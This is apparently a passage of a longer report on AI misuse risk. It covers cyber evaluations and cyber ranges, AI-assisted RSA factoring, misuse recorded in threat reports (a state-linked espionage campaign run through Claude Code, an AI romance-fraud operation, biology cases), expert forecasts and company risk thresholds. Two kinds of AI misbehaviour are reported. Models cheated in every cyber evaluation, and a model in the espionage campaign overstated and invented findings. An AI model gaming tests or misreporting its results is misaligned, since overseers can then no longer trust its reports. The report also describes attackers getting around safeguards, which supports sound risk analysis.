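The success rate rose from 0.8% to 72.4%, far too large a difference to be chance. But every trial started from a crash that somebody had already found, so the models didn't have to search for one. Anthropic also used a stand-in for the browser that lacked some of its protections, including the sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. The trials therefore measured only one stage of an attack, and the 181 successes were not 181 different attacks on people's browsers.

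The missing protections did not make a full attack impossible. Carlini and colleagues report a separate case in which the model combined four flaws into an exploit that got through a browser's barriers. This single case doesn't show how often the model could do this.

The comparison is most useful as evidence about bottlenecks. Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws, but only a month earlier Anthropic had written that it was far better at finding and fixing them than at exploiting them. Exploitation, the stage that had limited the whole attack, then became much easier within one generation. Someone who measured only the finding stage would have expected modest progress from the next model.

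In another test, which does not start from a known crash, Anthropic ran each model once at each of about 7,000 places where outside data enters open-source programs, and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the top level, complete control of the program, in ten cases, or about one run in 700, although the software had all the latest fixes. Many of the places presumably have no serious flaw to find, so not all the other runs were failures, but one in 700 is a better guide than 72% to what one run on arbitrary software would achieve.

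Anthropic says in its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model does at least as well as Mythos 5 on the company's cyber tests, and much better than Claude Opus 5 on nearly all of them, including the Firefox test.

### Attacks with many stages

Besides exploiting a flaw, an intruder usually has to move through the network, collect passwords and reach the target machine. The UK's AI Security Institute uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over, to test whether AI models can do this.

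The AI Security Institute's cyber range The Last Ones imitates an attack on a company in 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6 never finished, although its average of 16 steps was not very far below Mythos Preview's 22.

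A month later, the institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts per version, the improvement could be luck, but a small gain at each step can make a long attack much more likely to succeed. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3% chance of success at each step to complete 30% of attempts, and a 98.4% chance to complete 60%.

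OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon showed the same ability, completing the same range in 3 of 10 attempts in the May results. On the institute's separate set of expert-level tasks, it averaged 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

| Reported | Model | Simulated network | Attempts completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
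| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Cooling Tower is a range that includes industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial systems.

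### What the tests leave out

The usual objection to such results is that the targets are too easy, and the institute raised it about its own spring tests. The model started with access to a network that nobody was defending, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The institute said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

The institute then built harder ranges. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the institute's cyber team, adds that the design of the simulated company network had gone through a security review. GPT-5.6 Sol, which The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* names as the best model on The Last Ones in the summer, failed every attempt at Zero Energy.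 The objection was therefore right for that model, because its success on a weakly defended network did not carry over to a better defended one.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two newer OpenAI models took over the network in all twelve completed runs, without human help. With only twelve runs, the true success rate could be as low as 78% at the 95% confidence level, which would still be high. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

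Zero Energy had no security team watching, though, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The models also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions. In a July post, the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so completing a task does not always prove the skill that the testers wanted to measure.

The tests also left out things that could make a real attack easier. In the spring tests the institute limited how much computing each run could use, and models were still improving when they reached the limit. The models also worked without a skilled person to correct them. Low costs would also help an attacker who doesn't care which company is the victim, because that attacker can try many. To use invented figures, if each attempt cost $50 and real defences stopped 99 of every 100, then 1,000 attempts would cost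 $50,000 and about ten would succeed.

Another complaint is about which software was tested. Schneier and Lie expect models to do best on widely used open-source programs like those in their training data, and worst on software for medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks. They worry that an attacker who knows one of these fields could supply the knowledge the model lacks. A commenter on Schneier on Security replied that such software is typically so insecure that finding flaws in it doesn't require a model as good as Mythos Preview. Both points could be true, and tests on browsers and operating systems can't show which matters more.

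Tests on real systems would be more convincing, but they are hard to run safely on systems that belong to someone else. The institute tried the models on a staging copy of its own research platform, and in two weeks its staff found and fixed several real problems. This is evidence that the models' ability carries over to real systems when defenders use it with the owner's permission and knowledge of the system.

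### Shorter encryption keys

AI has also made an old weakness in encryption easier to exploit. RSA, a widely used method of encrypting data and signing messages, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. Longer numbers make keys safer, and specialists have long suspected that 1024-bit keys were becoming too short.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures that rely on 1024-bit RSA keys, and to factor the keys themselves, with less computation than before. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure. Two months earlier, an Anthropic researcher had used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number, as *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports.

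The weakness was old, but the agents contributed new methods for one stage of the attack. Existing defences still work, because anyone can switch to longer keys. The people at risk are those who still depend on old systems that nobody has upgraded. Factoring records have been rising for decades, and AI has probably brought forward a result that would have come anyway.

On 2 December, American agencies said that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies named no method and saw no immediate, widespread threat. Social media posts then claimed that a laboratory had broken 2048-bit RSA keys, but Stone (2026), in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*, found no public evidence for the claim.

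### Hours instead of weeks

After a company publishes a fix for a security flaw, devices remain vulnerable until they install it. This period is called the patch gap. Attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Intruders most often got in through software flaws, which accounted for 31% of breaches, according to a 2026 Verizon report cited by Hive Security.

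Until recently, turning a software fix into an exploit took scarce experts a long time. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, cite a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. They gave Anthropic's models, which had no internet access, 18 recent fixes for Firefox and 21 for Windows to see how fast the models could turn them into exploits.

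Mythos Preview produced working exploits for eight of the Firefox flaws in about 12 hours in total, the first in just under an hour. It also produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user's account full control of a Windows machine. The slowest of these took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*, and the eight cost $15,700 in total, about $2,000 each.

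The Windows results show the same bottleneck. Claude Opus 4.8, which was publicly available, could trigger 15 of the 21 flaws, close to Mythos Preview's 18, but it completed no exploit that took control of the machine.

The "hours instead of weeks" comparison is slightly uneven. The older figures start when a flaw becomes public and include the time before anyone chose to work on it, while the model's times start when it received the task. Researchers also spent about two hours preparing some of the Windows files in advance, and they counted the fastest of three attempts at each flaw. The Firefox test again used only part of the browser. Even if these differences account for a day or two, the model's times are still far shorter than a month.

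Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator without specialised expertise could turn a month's fixes into exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. This goes a little beyond what the experiment showed, since experts designed the set-up and prepared the files. They acknowledge that an attacker would still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

Companies may also be prioritizing the wrong flaws. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to lead to exploits. The model could trigger 13 of those 14, and it took full control through one rated "unlikely". The ratings were forecasts of which flaws human attackers would find worth their time, and they become less reliable when a model can do the work in hours.

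### Who gains first

Defenders can use the same ability, and in some ways they are better placed to benefit. A developer can search its own code before releasing it, and one fix protects everybody who installs it. Carlini and colleagues compare the models to fuzzers, which people once feared would mainly help attackers. Attackers did use fuzzers, but fuzzing is now a standard part of defence. The researchers expect AI to become useful for defence in the same way eventually, after a difficult transition.

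Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by initially restricting Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. SecurityWeek reports that by May the model had found 271 flaws in Firefox alone. Dealing with the flaws has been harder than finding them. Anthropic has confirmed further flaws that it hasn't sent to maintainers, because it and its partners lack people to review them. In a July survey of more than 80 American security leaders, cited by Help Net Security, 37% said the biggest barrier to better security was finding more flaws than they could fix.

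Finding a flaw and publishing a fix doesn't protect a device until the fix is installed. Until then, publication can make the device less safe, because attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw. Companies often delay installation because they have to test a fix first or shut down a system to apply it. Even a fairly fast Windows service typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of the devices in an organisation, and forces a restart only on day 11.

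Faster exploit development most affects organisations that patch fairly promptly. A device patched after 20 days is never exposed to an exploit that takes 30 days to write, but it is exposed for 19 days if the exploit takes one day. For a device patched after a year, the same change raises exposure only from 335 days to 364. However, the slower device also faces more exploits, because attackers no longer have to reserve expert labour for the most promising flaws.

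How long defenders have to adjust depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones, since nobody can withdraw open-weight models or monitor their use. In July, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap had held, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. The institute warned that its figures could not predict whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jump in April.

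Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, after the Zero Energy result. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, now releases minor updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. Developers can also rewrite important programs in languages that prevent entire types of mistake, which takes longer but leaves fewer flaws to fix. Neither faster updates nor rewritten programs help the owner of an old machine whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates.

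## Recorded misuse of deployed AI

Tests can show what a model can do for an attacker, but not whether attackers use it that way. The best public evidence of actual use comes from threat reports, in which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe misuse they have detected and what they did about it.

### How cases reach the reports

An AI developer can see what people ask its models. When a filter blocks a request, or investigators notice a group of accounts that behave alike, staff look at the wider activity, which can reveal a plan early. In a story carried by WDBO, Anthropic says it may notice an influence campaign that is still in preparation, whereas social media companies can detect one after its posts have appeared.

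An AI developer usually can't see what happens outside its service, so the better-supported cases combine its records with somebody else's. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups two security companies had already written about. In at least one case, someone had reportedly used the same e-mail address to open an account and to send fraudulent messages.

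Google also investigates break-ins for victims through its subsidiary Mandiant. According to CyberInsider, Google's quarterly reports draw on those investigations and on activity on its own platforms. Google can therefore find attacks that used another company's model. In May 2026 it reported that criminals had probably used AI to build an exploit for a zero-day vulnerability, but it did not think they had used its own model, Gemini. The Next Web says the discovery prevented a planned mass attack.

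These companies still miss a lot of misuse. WPTV reports that many of the networks OpenAI had banned by October 2025 were also using other models, such as Claude or DeepSeek. If someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no developer sees the conversation. Nobody knows how much misuse goes undetected on the companies' own services. If a company improves its detection rate from 10% to 20%, its count of misuse doubles even if the actual amount stays the same.

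It is even harder to learn whether an offender would have succeeded without AI, because a threat report has no control group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) tries to make the right comparison by estimating uplift, which the company defines as how much more harm AI caused than would have happened without it. Its investigators judge uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but they observe only what happened with AI.

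### "Old playbooks"

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) summed up these cases in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* by saying that offenders "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster". In the full report, OpenAI says it found no evidence of new tactics, or that its models had given offenders novel offensive capabilities.

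This is good evidence that attack routes mostly stay the same. It doesn't show whether they become more dangerous, though "move faster" is a reason to think some do. A fraudster who can run the same scam in half the time can make twice as many attempts, which doubles the expected harm in the four-factor formula if nothing else changes.

OpenAI also compared the offenders' methods with well-known ones. This comparison can show whether the methods were new, but not whether these people could have used them before.

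OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) describes much the same pattern. Offenders typically combined AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes used different models for different parts of the work. Judging by the contents of the full version, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), nearly all the case studies are scams or covert influence campaigns. Many people could already run a scam without AI, so these cases are weak evidence on whether AI makes previously impractical attacks feasible.

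People still do much of the work. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts linked to a Russian influence campaign that had set up a fake research centre in Latin America. Real employees seem to have produced much of the centre's published material, apparently without knowing whom they were working for (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

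In November 2025, a month after OpenAI's "old playbooks" report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a "new operational phase" in which attackers used malware that relied on AI to change its behaviour while running. Its title says that activity has crossed "a significant threshold". The February 2026 edition stressed productivity gains in familiar stages of an attack, and by May the group was writing of "industrial-scale" use. It is hard to tell from such phrases how much changed between one report and the next.

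### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025. The attackers, a group Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored, used the company's programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

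Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The group relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available security tools, and its own software mainly connected those tools to the AI. The attack route was therefore already known, but the AI now did most of the work that people used to do.

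The campaign is much weaker evidence of how much AI increased the danger. If "a handful" means five, the group compromised about one target in six, but there is no figure for how well it would have done with human operators. Anthropic calls the group well-resourced and professionally coordinated, so it could presumably have attacked at least some of these targets without AI. The most likely gain from AI is that a few people could attack more targets at once. Anthropic adds that less experienced groups can now potentially run attacks like this, but that is a prediction the case did not demonstrate.

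The model also hindered the group by often overstating its findings and occasionally making them up. For example, it reported obtaining passwords that didn't work. The operators had to check all its findings, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The account calls for some caution. Anthropic named no victims and listed none of the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same intruders, so outsiders had little to check. The 80% to 90% figure depends on how work is counted, since choosing a target may take a minute and matter more than a thousand automated requests. Anthropic also sells the model, and used the report to argue that Claude's abilities are crucial for defence.

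Anthropic's September 2026 report is easier to check because it includes technical traces for several groups. Anthropic also points out that Microsoft independently described one of a Russian espionage group's methods in July.

### Fewer people and more victims

That report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and its boldest claim is that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". One French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw. The same person took about 140,000 records, some about people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. A separate group, which included two undergraduates, targeted roughly 50 organisations.

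These small operations had large results, but it isn't clear that the people behind them were novices. One of the students had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. To tell how much AI added, we would need to know what these people could do before they had it. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable and novel cases, so the cases don't show how common such operations are.

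The best example of misuse at scale is a romance fraud run by a Chinese company, which had more than 20 dating apps on which AI personas posed as real people. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 users, and Claude handled roughly 2.36 million messages. AI removed most of the labour cost of this old type of fraud. Without it, the company would have needed about 350 people, each writing one message a minute for eight hours every day, to handle the same volume.

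The company still recruited real people, about one for every three AI personas, because Claude couldn't make live video calls or follow users on social media. In the five-stage model, a stage that AI can't do limits the whole route. The company got around this limit by paying people to do that work, which is possible when the missing skill is common and cheap to hire but would be much harder if the skill took years to learn.

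Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, no case in the report involved Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos series. The record of misuse therefore lags behind the laboratory tests. There may be so few cases because those models have stronger safeguards, or because misuse of them went undetected.

### Five biology cases

Anthropic's report also includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. All five involved people who had bypassed the company's ban on use in certain countries. Anthropic knew of no other company that had published evidence of this kind about its own platform.

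| Subject | What Claude contributed | Effect of the safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virus research | Later, editing of research write-ups | Blocked the original requests for help with a grant application |
| Virus research | Limited help with planning and data analysis | Confined the work to weaker models |
| Virus research | A complete grant application in about an hour | None |
| Toxins | Help with research software | Largely none |
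| Toxins | Help with research and progress reports | Largely none |

Anthropic describes the users as working scientists and says it is not claiming that they meant to do anything wrong. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld their names partly because it was unsure of their aims. Much of the work had a plausible medical purpose. In one of the toxin cases, the stated goal was to develop new painkillers and other medicines.

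Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could tell from the cases whether the research was linked to a weapons programme. One project involved a military institute, but he pointed out that the American military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. To judge intent, he would want to see the researchers' publications, their funding and other evidence of a weapons programme. The efforts to get round Anthropic's restrictions could mean the scientists were being secretive, or that they wanted the best tools for their work.

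One researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain proteins vague in progress reports. This is perhaps the most suspicious detail, but a scientist might also do that to protect unpublished results.

Anthropic banned the accounts. In the blocked grant application case, it also told other AI companies and the authorities, but the people running the platform behind the requests returned within days. They had also arranged for other companies' models to receive the requests Claude refused. Gounder notes that Anthropic didn't say whether those models answered. If they did, the refusals may have changed little except which company had a record of the conversation.

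The filter worked as designed in the toxin cases, because it is meant to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, not to stop scientists from studying new molecules. Anthropic concluded that a filter can't reliably identify intent in such work, and that advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only to trusted users. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, welcomed the company's efforts but said it was bad news that they were voluntary.

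The people in these five cases had training, belonged to institutions and in some cases had laboratories, so the cases are closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls raising the ceiling than to lowering barriers. None involves a novice trying to recreate a known weapon. That is only slightly reassuring, because Anthropic selected the cases and would never see a novice who used an open-weight model.

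A separate search comes closer to showing how common such work is. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some had notable potential for harm, but the company didn't say how many.

### An attack with no human in the loop

On 16 November 2026, Google reported what it believes is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. The system watched for fixes to widely used software, worked out which flaws they closed and attacked sites that were still exposed (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). It seems to have targeted French websites in media, entertainment and education. Comments in the code led Google to think the operators speak Russian.

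This goes further than the 2025 campaign, in which people approved each main step, though someone still had to build the system and switch it on. A year earlier, Anthropic had considered a model's invented results an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They probably matter less here because a program can automatically test whether a break-in worked.

This attack also used a known method, exploiting the patch gap, with less human labour. Google says such tools are faster but less stealthy and leave obvious traces. Since that makes them easier to detect, quieter automated attacks may be missing from the record.

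### Counting attacks

Google's counts of exploited software flaws can show whether attacks are becoming more frequent, which individual cases can't. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that attackers exploited 141 flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

| Average per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
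| Exploited flaws | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Exploited as zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited after disclosure (the difference) | about 3 | about 7 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates high risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |

The monthly rate rose by two thirds, and the rate for high-risk flaws quadrupled. More than half of the overall increase came from flaws that were already public, as we would expect if AI were making known weaknesses easier to exploit.

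*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) says in its summary that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of vulnerability discovery and exploitation. Google's researchers measured the pace, but AI's share of the change is their interpretation. For flaws that were already public, they wrote only that "it is possible" attackers find it easier to use AI to turn them into exploits.

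Part of the increase could come from more flaws being made public. Monthly disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed this year. If that share stayed constant, more disclosures would mean more exploited flaws, even if attackers had no AI.

Disclosures were rising long before this. Greig (2026), in *Google*, cites American government figures showing that submissions to the national database grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year. In the first three months of 2026, submissions were a third higher than a year earlier, which is close to the old trend. The doubling since January is therefore a real acceleration, and its timing fits the arrival of models that are good at finding flaws. But the records have no standard label for flaws that AI discovered, so nobody can measure AI's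 contribution from them.

Defenders' use of AI can also lead to attacks, whether or not the attackers use AI themselves. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in a remote-access product. The product's maker disclosed the flaw in February, and one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days. Five more groups were doing so within a week.

Google's latest figure is 22 exploited zero-days in August, compared with an average of 11 a month earlier in the year. If such flaws turned up independently at a steady average of 11 a month, about one month in 450 would have 22 or more. But they aren't fully independent, since one campaign can use several flaws at once, and a single month is weak evidence of a trend.

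Counts of attempted exploits are less informative. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most of them didn't work, and AI had probably written them.

Evidence about speed is still mostly anecdotal. In one case in Google's autumn report, criminals used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large operation to steal passwords and other credentials in under six hours, but there is no figure for how long they would have needed without AI. The cost of attacks is harder to find out, partly because some offenders don't pay for the AI they use. The activist in Anthropic's report ran a month-long campaign entirely on access stolen from the company's customers.

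## Forecasts and company risk thresholds

Threat reports cover attacks that people have already tried, but a company has to decide how to release a model before the public can misuse it. Nobody can measure the danger directly, because that would mean giving the model to people who want to cause a disaster and counting how many succeed. Trials with harmless stand-ins are possible, but models change before the trials finish, and the trials don't measure how many people would try or how many the police would catch.

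Because the evidence is incomplete, forecasters must use judgement to estimate the probability of outcomes, and companies must use it to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute has done the most detailed work of this kind on AI and biology. For its first survey, reported in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028. They also asked how the answer would change if AI had certain abilities by early 2026, or if certain safeguards were in place. The experts' medians below come from the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language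 models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

| Condition | Median probability for 2028 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on orders of genetic material | 0.4% |

These figures are probably less precise than they look. If half of all non-experts could make a virus, that would be much closer to a disaster than a high mark on a written test, yet the median risk estimate was slightly higher for the test.

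A conditional forecast also isn't an estimate of what an ability would cause. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. Someone told to assume that it had done so by early 2026 might conclude that AI was advancing much faster than expected and would have many other dangerous abilities by 2028. Part of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may reflect the risk from those other abilities.

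OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists by April 2025, so on the experts' own figures, the risk for 2028 was 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed another panel some months later, the median was 0.3% again, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two panels had different members, so the lower median doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent, but it is a good reason not to quote 1.5% as the current risk.

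### Predicting the laboratory trial

The later panel had 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry and colleagues asked them to predict how many novices in the Active Site trial would complete all three core tasks, with and without AI.

| | Internet only | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
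| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters overestimated both the novices and the AI. Superforecasters came closest to the actual rates and virologists were furthest off, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

The ranking of the two groups also depends on the measure. The virologists' median forecasts imply that AI makes success about 1.3 times as likely, and the superforecasters' imply that it makes success twice as likely. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for the core tasks was 1.32, with a wide margin of error. The virologists may therefore have been about right on how much AI helps but misjudged how hard the work is for a beginner.

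Three months later, 65 of the 77 panellists answered again, after seeing the result and each other's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems right, because a trial with only nine successes is weak evidence.

The forecasts also spanned a notably narrower range in the second round than in the first, when the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Parry and colleagues suggest that seeing the result and the other forecasts led to greater consensus. We can't tell how much each contributed, and moving towards a group's average makes people agree more but doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

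The institute also asked people how they would estimate the risk if a future trial had a different result. If 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks and only 5% of those without it did, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%, which Parry and colleagues describe as a doubling. If half of the novices succeeded, it would be 1.3%.

Both answers are close to what we would get if about a third of the risk grew in proportion to novices' success and the rest stayed the same. This pattern is reasonable because the question covers laboratory accidents and attacks by trained people, which depend little on what novices can do. But the doubling is a forecast, and nobody has observed such an uplift in this kind of trial or an outbreak that followed from one.

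The panel didn't expect an uplift that large soon. Its median forecast for novices with AI was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. In a group the size of Active Site's, 7% is about five people, one more than in 2025. These forecasts may be too low, because the panel made them before Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held novices back. Forecasters had overestimated AI in the laboratory trial but underestimated it on the virology test, so there is no simple correction.

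### How much a forecast can show

Researchers can score predictions of a trial's results within months, but predictions of a rare epidemic are almost impossible to score. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be 86% if the true risk were 1.5% a year and 97% if it were 0.3%, so a decade without one would only slightly favour the lower figure.

Accurate predictions about the trial are also only weak evidence that someone can predict epidemics. The 15 people who predicted the trial most accurately originally gave a median risk of 0.18%, not far below the whole panel's 0.3%.

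The surveys are more useful for learning which evidence would change people's minds. Panellists committed to a prediction before the result came out, so they couldn't say afterwards that they had expected it all along.

Surveys can also help compare policies. In the 2025 survey, the safeguards reduced the estimated risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine tenths of the increase over the baseline that AI had caused. That scenario assumed that leading models were closed and hard to misuse, and that major economies required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The assumption about models is already doubtful because capable open-weight models exist.

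### Known and novel threats in company policies

A 0.3% risk estimate isn't enough for a company to decide whether to release a particular model. OpenAI and Anthropic instead describe a dangerous ability in advance and specify the safeguards it requires. Both distinguish between helping people with little training produce known threats and helping experts develop novel ones.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could introduce unprecedented ones. The latest available version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) makes a similar distinction between "non-novel" and "novel" weapons.

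| | Known threats | Novel threats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole process for a regulated or novel one without human intervention |
| Anthropic | Can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" create or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons with potential for catastrophic harm |

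OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. So neither company's threshold for known threats is about people with no training at all.

Anthropic's threshold for known threats covers more of the route than OpenAI's, because it includes deploying the weapon and requires the potential for a catastrophe. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold first. For novel threats, Anthropic has in mind a well-funded team that, without AI help, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

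Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a fixed baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023, much as OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 for comparison. If the baseline moved with each release, several small improvements could add up to a large one without any single model crossing the threshold.

At the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, and development must stop until the company has specified adequate ones. For known weapons, Anthropic plans to keep using filters to block dangerous requests, searching for ways around those filters, and protecting the model from theft. For novel weapons, it plans to cover more kinds of use with protections that are at least as strong.

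### Acting without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these stricter protections, which it calls ASL-3. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold for helping people who have basic training.

The decision followed from Anthropic's policy, which since October 2024 had required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the thresholds, instead of a fixed set of tests. Poor tests make that case harder to establish, so they lead to stronger safeguards, whereas they would lead to weak ones if safeguards were required only after proof of danger.

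An example with invented figures shows why this can be sensible. Suppose lacking safeguards when they are needed costs 50 times as much as having them. If the safeguards always work, they are worth having whenever the chance that the model has the dangerous ability is above 2%. To rule the ability out, a company would need evidence that the chance is below 2%. A trial like Active Site's can't provide that, because its result was compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate.

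The decision on Claude Opus 4 is therefore not evidence that the model helped novices, and the Active Site result is not evidence that Anthropic was wrong to act.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. Its *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced that the company had "decided to treat" its new agent as High capability in biology, but did not say that the agent had reached that level.

The clearest test of the approach so far comes from software. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a then-unreleased model. It tightened its controls and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had gathered more evidence and concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. Acting early gained the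 company more than three weeks.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI, as a precaution, paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. Its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to its computing needs. Constantin adds that OpenAI is rewriting its safety framework because the current one no longer fits the systems it is building.

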